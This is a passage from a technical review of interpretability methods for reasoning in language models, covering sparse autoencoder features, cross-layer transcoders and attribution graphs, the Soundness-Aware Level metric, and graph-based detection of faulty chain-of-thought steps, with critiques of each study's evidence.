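The controls target the token-level SAEs in particular. The cue-free versions leave out words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and the cue-only versions include such words. Nobody did the same with the words or themes that most activate the Mean-Chunk features. Wang and colleagues defend the design by pointing out that someone searching for examples of reasoning will want the ones without obvious cue words. That justifies using the test to measure how useful the features are for search, but the test favours the chunk-level SAEs when it is used to compare how well the features represent reasoning.

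A feature that represents setbacks rather than backtracking could also pass both controls. It would fire on the stuck piano and the stuck wardrobe and stay off for the tenant in the lobby, because the cue-only version replaces all the events and so removes the obstacle along with the change of plan. Ruling this out would require a passage in which the piano gets stuck and the movers keep pushing until it scrapes past the corner.

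Wang and colleagues also don't report results for a linear probe on the averaged activations, so the 66% may be due to the averaging rather than the SAE.

Even so, the result weakens one explanation for the failures that Ma and colleagues found, which is that SAE features can follow only surface cues. If that were true, no feature should detect two-thirds of the cue-free passages. The choice of unit seems to matter, as the arithmetic of averaging suggests. The Mean-Chunk feature still misses a third of the cue-free passages, so it falls short of the stability under paraphrase that Ma and colleagues require.

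### Valid deductions from stated rules

None of the five relations is deductive validity. Induction isn't deductively valid, because the next example can always break the pattern. Conditional assumption comes closest, but a passage can count as an example even if it reasons badly from its assumption. As with the uncertainty features from reasoning traces, a program could use the conditional assumption feature to detect that a passage makes an assumption, but not to identify the assumption or what follows from it.

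Averaging may make validity harder to detect. If each activation depended only on its own word, the valid and invalid arguments about Mira would have identical averages, so any difference must come from how context changes the activations. A single "not" could reverse the conclusion but directly affect only one of 128 tokens, so it would change the average only slightly unless the model also marks the words that the "not" applies to, as Llama does for the translation feature described earlier.

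Chunking also loses context, because the language model reads each chunk separately in training. The features for a chunk containing a conclusion therefore can't reflect rules stated in the previous chunk. The step-level SAE avoids this problem because its encoder reads the context along with the step. It would be the more natural choice for comparing valid and invalid arguments made from the same words. On PrOntoQA, forward chaining could label the arguments without a judge.

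## Reading inference rules from links between features

A deduction moves from premises to a conclusion, and even a perfect feature for a whole reasoning step would not show how the model made that move. If a model infers that Mira is a musician from the fact that she is a violinist, the inference may consist of the "violinist" feature activating the "musician" feature. Some researchers trace such links inside the model, one prompt at a time. Others estimate them from how often features occur together in thousands of texts, or use the overall pattern of links to detect mistakes.

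### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE at one layer describes the model's state at that layer but not how the model computes the next state. Adding an SAE at a second layer doesn't solve this, because the MLPs between the two layers respond non-linearly. How strongly a feature in the first SAE affects one in the second would depend on what else is active.

A transcoder takes the place of the MLP. It receives the MLP's input x and tries to produce the MLP's output by way of a short list of active features:

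z = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

These formulas are almost the same as an SAE's, but the training loss compares ŷ with the MLP's output instead of with x, so the features have to approximate the MLP's computation.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs at their own layer and every later one. Its reconstruction at layer 3, for example, is:

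ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁ is the list of feature values at layer 1, and D₁₃ contains the directions that those features add at layer 3. The largest version, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features.

An attribution graph maps the links between active features on a single prompt. It also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the likely next tokens, and for the errors in the transcoder's reconstruction. The link from a source feature s to a target t has the weight:

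A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The strength of a link is the source feature's value multiplied by a weight, which is the amount that each unit of the source adds to the target's input on this prompt. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a value of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5. The link is then 2.0. If a "state" feature adds 0.6 and an error node adds 0.4, the "Texas" feature's total input is 3.0, and two-thirds of it comes from "Dallas". The "Texas" feature switches on if this total exceeds its threshold.

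The contributions add up in this way only because Ameisen and colleagues hold parts of the model fixed, most importantly its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves to each token from earlier ones. They also prune the graph, typically removing nine in ten nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group those with related meanings by hand.

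### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but a model could have memorised the whole sentence.

In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, and the features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Other links go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", skipping Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs the two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

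A graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so they tested the original model by changing groups of features.

| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Inhibit "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Inhibit the features that promote capitals | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

For the last test, the researchers found the "California" features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then turned the "Texas" features down and the "California" features up in the original prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Damage to the model might also have stopped it from answering "Austin", but was very unlikely to make it answer "Sacramento". Swaps with other places worked too, although some places that aren't US states needed a stronger edit.

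Lindsey and colleagues inhibit a group of features by setting each one to a negative multiple of its original value. This is a larger change than ablation, and it never occurs on real text. Their procedure also holds the earlier layers at values that match the graph's predictions, so some agreement with the graph is automatic. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's answers, where agreement isn't automatic.

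The swap is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate state, but the prompt contains no premises, so the model has to remember that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. It could store each state's capital as a separate fact and still respond to every swap as it does. Deduction from stated rules requires more, such as using "The capital of Daxland is Blick" to answer a question about a town in Daxland.

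### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas result therefore shows that this model can do two-step reasoning internally, but not how often it does.

Reconstruction error is one reason for the failures. The average error of the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%, and for a smaller 18-layer research model it was 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original's in only half of the cases. (They used prompts on which the original model was right but not very confident.)

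To make a graph, researchers add the missing part back as error nodes, so the output on that prompt matches the model's exactly. But an error node has no incoming links. If part of the step from Texas to Austin runs through one, the graph shows that part's effect on the answer but not where it came from.

An exact match on one prompt also doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues compared how the corrected version and the original model respond to small changes. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.72). These results support short links more than the long chains that a five-hop deduction would need.

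We also can't infer how many steps the model takes from the number of links. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with separate transcoders for each layer contains a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features at the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other. If these features also strengthen each other in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

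Fixed attention patterns cause a different kind of gap. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model correctly completes the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, although the model has to take it into account. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the word mainly affects where the model attends. The graph traces the information that attention moves between tokens but doesn't explain why the model attends to those tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding these to the graph.

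Other groups can now repeat this kind of analysis. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of open models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained its own cross-layer transcoders to replicate the method on a simple mechanism. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have also published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. This work tests whether the method depends on Anthropic's models and code, not how many prompts it can explain.

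### Rules estimated from many texts

Even a readable graph can take a trained person an hour or two to understand. In *Soundness-Aware Level*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) look for links on a much larger scale. They aim to predict which models will become good at reasoning after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by rewarding answers that a program can check.

Each of seven models has its own cross-layer SAE, trained on 128,000 maths questions and that model's own written-out answers. The SAE reconstructs the activations at eight layers, each from features at that layer and earlier ones. Unlike a cross-layer transcoder, it isn't trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs.

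ActivationReasoning relies on rules that a user supplies, whereas Wu and colleagues extract theirs from the features. A rule has one or two features as premises and one as its conclusion. Their example is that the features for "√" and "4" together lead to the feature for "2". For a premise P and a conclusion Q, they estimate the rule's probability as:

p(Q | P) = (count(P, Q) + β) / (count(P) + 2β)

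The constant β, which can be 1, keeps rules with very few examples from getting extreme probabilities. Count(P) is the number of texts in which the premise is active. Count(P, Q) is supposed to be the number in which the premise leads to the conclusion. Wu and colleagues decide this by comparing how often the two features are active in each text. They explain this as counting the layers in which a feature is active, but their printed algorithm counts tokens. In both versions, a text supports the rule if the premise is active more often than the conclusion.

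An invented example with 120 texts shows what this comparison does.

| Number of texts | Times "violinist" is active | Times "musician" is active |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 5 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 |

Each feature is active in 100 texts, and both are active together in 80. The next table gives each rule's probability with β = 1, computed first from these 80 shared texts and then from the two versions of the count that Wu and colleagues print.

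| Rule | Both features active | Formula in the main text | Algorithm in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist → musician | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Musician → violinist | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The first column can't distinguish a rule from its converse. The algorithm requires both features to be active, so for the valid rule it counts only the 30 texts where both are active and "violinist" is active more often. This gives a probability of 31/102, or 0.30. The formula in the main text also counts the 20 texts where "musician" never appears, because 2 is more than 0, so it counts failures of the rule as support for it. Wu and colleagues presumably used the algorithm, which avoids this mistake.

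Both versions favour the invalid rule in this example. A general concept often has more occasions to be active than a specific one, so the comparison tends to make the general concept the premise. The comparison also doesn't reliably measure order. A feature active at layers 6, 7 and 8 would count as coming before one active at layers 1 and 2, because it is active at more layers.

### From co-occurrence to implication

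Even a correct count of which feature comes first wouldn't show that one feature implies the other. Suppose "divide both sides" follows "solve for x" in 90% of texts, but also appears in 90% of the texts without "solve for x". Then "solve for x" doesn't make "divide both sides" any more likely, yet the rule gets a probability of about 0.9. Wu and colleagues don't compare a rule's probability with how common its conclusion is overall. Two features can also occur together because a third causes both, or because textbooks put certain phrases near each other.

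An intervention could separate these cases, but Wu and colleagues argue that interventions are a poor way to find logical rules. Turning off the features for "√" and "4" should not turn off the feature for "2" if the text also contains "1 + 1", because a conclusion can follow from more than one set of premises. They add that testing millions of rules this way would take too much computing power.

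The first argument applies to turning premises off, but not to turning them on. If "√" and "4" really lead to "2", activating both should raise the value of "2" in a text that gives no other reason for it. Swapping California for Texas was a test of this kind. The amount of work required is a better objection, although Wu and colleagues could have tested a small sample of their rules. They acknowledge that their study includes no interventions and leaves causality open.

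### Grading the rules

Wu and colleagues then had the language model DeepSeek-R1 grade each rule as strict, plausible or "no" (a spurious link). They gave it only the feature descriptions, not the probabilities or the texts. The table gives three rules from Qwen-2.5-7B, slightly shortened.

| Premises | Conclusion | Probability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "≡"; "$a" used as a variable | Algebraic equations that end in numbers | 0.98 | Strict |
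| Steps such as "solve for x"; "which" | "Divide both sides" | 0.90 | Plausible |
| Start of a LaTeX formula; "$" | "According to the problem" | 0.29 | No |

The first rule isn't a theorem, because a text can contain "≡" and a variable without going on to an equation that ends in a number. Wu and colleagues accept that their strict rules are reliable patterns in context, not formal truths. The rules are like this partly because Wu and colleagues asked the grader whether the premise can point towards the conclusion appearing later in a solution. They also mentioned theorems in the instructions, but this question is about what tends to come next in a text.

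To check the grades, one researcher graded 60 rules independently. Agreement with DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.566, and DeepSeek-R1 was particularly bad at recognising strict rules. Random mistakes would tend to make the three groups more alike, so they probably didn't create the differences between models. Systematic mistakes could have created them, for instance if DeepSeek-R1 favours clearly worded descriptions and some models' features are easier to describe.

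### The soundness score

For each grade, Wu and colleagues make a histogram of the rules' probabilities. The Soundness-Aware Level (SAL) measures how different the three histograms are:

SAL = ⅓ [KL(S ‖ M) + KL(P ‖ M) + KL(N ‖ M)]

S, P and N are the histograms for strict, plausible and spurious rules, and M is their average. KL is the same divergence that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used to compare predictions. SAL is 0 if the histograms are identical and reaches its maximum of log₂ 3, about 1.58, if no two of them overlap.

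In a simplified case, the histograms have only two bars, for probabilities below and above 0.5. If 90% of strict rules, 50% of plausible ones and 10% of spurious ones are in the upper bar, the average is 50% and SAL is (0.53 + 0 + 0.53) / 3, or 0.35. SAL would still be 0.35 if the figures for strict and spurious rules were swapped, so that the model gave high probabilities to most spurious rules and low ones to most strict rules. SAL measures only separation, so the histograms are needed to tell whether the sound rules are the more probable ones.

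In Qwen-2.5-7B, most strict rules have probabilities above 0.8, most spurious rules have low probabilities, and SAL is 0.201. In Llama-3.1-8B, probabilities are mostly high in all three groups, and SAL is 0.058. One possible reason is that many of Llama's features are active in most texts, which would give almost any rule a high probability.

Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the seven models that predicts the error rate on maths benchmarks after reinforcement learning:

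error rate = exp(−4.25 × SAL^1.09)

This gives an accuracy of about 52% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. The curve accounts for 98.5% of the variance among the seven models, or 87.2% when each model is predicted from the other six.

The fit is close, but it rests on only seven models, four of them from the Qwen-2.5 family. Ranking the models by SAL gave the same order as their average accuracy after training, except for one swapped pair of neighbours (a rank correlation of 0.964). Ranking them by their MATH-500 accuracy before training matched that order exactly. Wu and colleagues reply that SAL doesn't require problems with known answers. But it does require training a new SAE for each model, which took about 60 hours on eight A100 processors for the largest one.

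The features also reconstruct the model's activations poorly, with a normalised error between 0.65 and 0.80. This is several times the error of the transcoders used in the Dallas example, although Wu and colleagues call it relatively low. The count can't include rules that depend on information lost in the reconstruction.

The links are also harder to interpret because each model wrote its own texts. A model that writes orderly solutions will produce orderly co-occurrences of features, whatever happens inside it, and would probably also do well after further training. Many features in the example rules stand for visible patterns such as "formula" or "$". Giving all seven models the same texts, and counting these patterns directly in those texts, would help separate the models' internal links from their writing.

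### Detecting errors from the shape of a graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) judged individual reasoning steps, whereas SAL assigns one number to a whole model. They replaced every MLP in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a transcoder and computed an attribution graph for each step the model wrote. They trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the step was correct.

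The model solved Boolean expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not", and arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers. After each step, the model wrote out the simplified expression, and a program checked whether its value still matched the original's. A step stayed in the dataset only if a larger language model gave the same result as the program. The dataset also excludes everything after the first mistake, because a later step can be correct in itself but start from a wrong number.

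These checks are weaker for Boolean expressions because there are only two possible values, so a wrong simplification can easily evaluate to the correct value. The third task was GSM8K, for which all the labels came from the larger model.

The classifier receives summary measurements of each graph, in three groups:

- overall figures, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token
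- the features' values, their influence on the output and their distribution over the layers
- the pattern of links, such as their density, the presence of hubs and the shortest path from the prompt to the output

The table gives its AUC on each task. The probe is a small neural network trained on the average activation over the step. The last column gives the best result from a classifier trained on only one of the other tasks.

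| Task | Steps that are wrong | Best other method | Probe | Graph classifier | Trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On arithmetic, the graph classifier is clearly better than the alternatives. It keeps its advantage when the expressions all have the same number of operators, so it can't simply be recognising long problems. But errors are so rare that even an AUC of 0.92 produces many false alarms. To catch 95% of the errors, the classifier has to flag 37% of the correct steps. Out of 1,000 steps, it would flag about 11 wrong ones and 366 correct ones. The Boolean result is less certain because the test set contains only about 50 wrong steps.

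The probes did little better than chance, and on two of the three tasks they worked best on the token embeddings, which the first layer has not yet processed. They were therefore a weak baseline for the graph classifier. A simple logistic regression on the same graph measurements did about as well as the graph classifier, so the graph classifier's advantage over the probes doesn't come from using a more complex type of classifier.

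### What the classifier detects

The pattern of links mattered least. Removing it lowered the AUC on arithmetic only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the measurements of individual features lowered it to 0.88. The links still contribute indirectly, because a feature's influence depends on them. But the classifier never uses what the features mean, so it could flag a step because an unusual number of features are active in the last layers, without any information about which inference went wrong.

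One of the classifier's measurements is the influence of the error nodes. The classifier could therefore flag a step because the transcoders reconstruct it badly, which might happen more often with unusual text. It would then be using the part of the computation that the graph doesn't explain. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this measurement separately.

Each graph explains what the model is about to write at the end of a step, when any mistake has already been written. The signal could therefore come from the model's reaction to a wrong number rather than from the computation that produced it. With graphs from just before the step, the AUC fell to 0.69 on Boolean expressions and 0.86 on arithmetic, and stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K. These scores are still higher than those of the other methods, so the graphs give some advance warning of mistakes, although each covers only the first token of the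 step.

Fixed attention patterns also limit what the graph includes. In one Boolean example, the model dropped a pair of brackets, which changed the order of operations. If it made this mistake because it attended to the wrong part of the expression, the graph would include the mistake's consequences but not its cause.

The classifiers transferred badly from one task to another, which suggests they had not learned a general sign of faulty inference. The one trained on GSM8K scored 0.46 on Boolean expressions, and the one trained on Boolean expressions scored 0.44 on GSM8K, both slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks gave scores of 0.65, 0.91 and 0.71, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it is trained on examples of each. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signs of error are highly specific to the task.

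### Two corrected mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two arithmetic mistakes. In 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the other 7 first. The graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

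In another test, the model was solving −(5 + 4 × 9). It reached 41, then incorrectly computed −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers strengthened a feature for multiplication, the model instead multiplied 41 by −1 and got the correct answer, −41.

These edits show that a graph can point to a feature that affects a mistake, but they are much weaker evidence that the feature represents the faulty inference. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next word, so suppressing one for multiplication may just stop the model from writing "Multiply", leaving "Add" as the most likely word. Zhao and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They report two successes but no success rate or comparison with edits to other active features.

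### Testing the links on stated premises

The three methods would give different kinds of evidence about the argument "Every violinist is a musician. Mira is a violinist. So Mira is a musician." An attribution graph could trace a causal path from "violinist" to "musician" on this prompt, and a swap could test that path. SAL's method would show that the two features often occur together, which could also be true of a model that ignores the premises. Zhao and colleagues' classifier might flag the conclusion "So Mira is a pilot", but it wouldn't identify the rule that this conclusion breaks. A classifier trained on arithmetic might not flag the conclusion at all.

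A path from "violinist" to "musician" could also reflect word association. Changing the first premise to "Every violinist is a plumber" would rule that out, because a model that answers "plumber" must have used the premise. In the graph, the "plumber" features should then depend on the first sentence. Replacing the "plumber" features there with "baker" features should change the answer to "baker".

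The same edit would also work on a model that copies the last word of the first sentence. A test that rules out copying would need a prompt with several rules, such as "Every violinist is a plumber. Every pilot is a baker", and an edit that changes Mira's profession from violinist to pilot. The model would then have to attend to a different premise, so a graph with fixed attention patterns would not show how the model selects the rule. None of the three studies used such problems.
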